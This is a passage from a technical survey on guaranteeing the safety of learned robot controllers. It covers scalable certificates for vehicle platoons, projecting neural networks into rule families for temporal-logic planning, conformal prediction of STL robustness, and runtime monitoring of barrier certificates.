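Repeated structure in a system can keep computation from growing with the system's size. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) deals with platoons of vehicles that follow one another. Training and verifying from scratch didn't finish for 30 or 300 vehicles. But vehicles relate to their neighbours in the same way in every platoon, so the policy and certificates for three vehicles carry over to longer platoons with no extra computation.

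### Networks restricted during training

Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, restrict the networks during training so that a program can predict their behaviour without analysing each one afterwards. The networks use rectified linear units, so each one divides the state space into regions and applies a fixed linear rule in each region to compute the action. Before training, the designer chooses families of such rules. After gradient descent, a projection changes the network's weights only as much as needed to bring its rules into its family.

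For example, a family might contain all rules that turn the wheels by 0.4 to 0.6 degrees for each degree of error in the car's heading. If gradient descent arrives at 0.7, the projection reduces it to 0.6. A shield projects unsafe actions in a similar way, but this projection happens once, during training, and changes the network.

Training produces a library of networks before anyone has chosen the map or the formula. Once the task is known, a program builds a finite MDP in which each network corresponds to a transition. Planning on a finite MDP is a solved problem, so the program can select the networks that satisfy the formula and combine them into one planner. The finite MDP also provides the memory that a temporal task requires.

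The formulas must be either bounded, meaning every operator has a time limit, or co-safe, meaning a finite beginning of a run is always enough to establish success. Neither type includes □◇A or □¬crater without a time limit.

Sun and Shoukry assume that a simulator gives an approximate model of the robot during training. Before planning the task, their program uses a Gaussian process to learn how the real robot differs from this model, then calculates the transition probabilities from the Gaussian process's predictions. The guarantee therefore depends on the Gaussian process, as it did for Cai and Vasile's barrier functions. It also depends on a finite model of a continuous space, and the size of this model usually grows quickly with the number of state variables.

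In tests in simulation and on a real robotic vehicle, the planner reportedly carried out tasks it hadn't trained on. Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones, failed on some of those tasks. It has particular trouble when a new route passes obstacles on a different side from the training routes.

### Conformal prediction

Without a trustworthy model of the robot, a designer can still draw conclusions from recorded runs using conformal prediction, a statistical method that assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the distribution. Suppose the lowest robustness degree for the robot's STL formula across 99 runs is 0.12. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new run scores below 0.12 with probability at most 1 percent.

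In 2023 Lars Lindemann and others applied the method to robots in the middle of a run. A learned predictor estimates the rest of the trajectory, and the recorded runs show how far off it tends to be. Suppose in 95 of 99 runs, the predicted robustness ten seconds into the run was at most 0.3 too high. If the prediction at the same point of a new run is 0.5, the final robustness will be at least 0.2, with a 95 percent guarantee. If the prediction is 0.1, a violation is possible and the robot can switch to a backup.

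The 95 percent is an average over all runs. If one run in twenty crosses ice and the predictor is always wrong there, the guarantee still holds but is worthless on ice. The guarantee no longer applies if the robot changes its behaviour in response to the predictions, because later runs will differ from the recorded ones. A later version of the method allows for a limited change in conditions, but the designer has to know the limit from another source. For example, if the change alters the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, the permitted error rate rises from 5 to 8 percent.

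Recorded runs are also finite, so statistical methods usually need a deadline, as Žikelić and colleagues (2023) point out. A certificate needs no deadline, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model, whereas recorded runs can come from the real robot.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, both from October 2026, are about monitoring certificates during operation. The inequality behind the certificate already provides a simple test of the model. If the model is right, V has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at 20 would rarely be false. In the corridor, where V doubles with each cell, the alarm would go off two cells before the stairwell.
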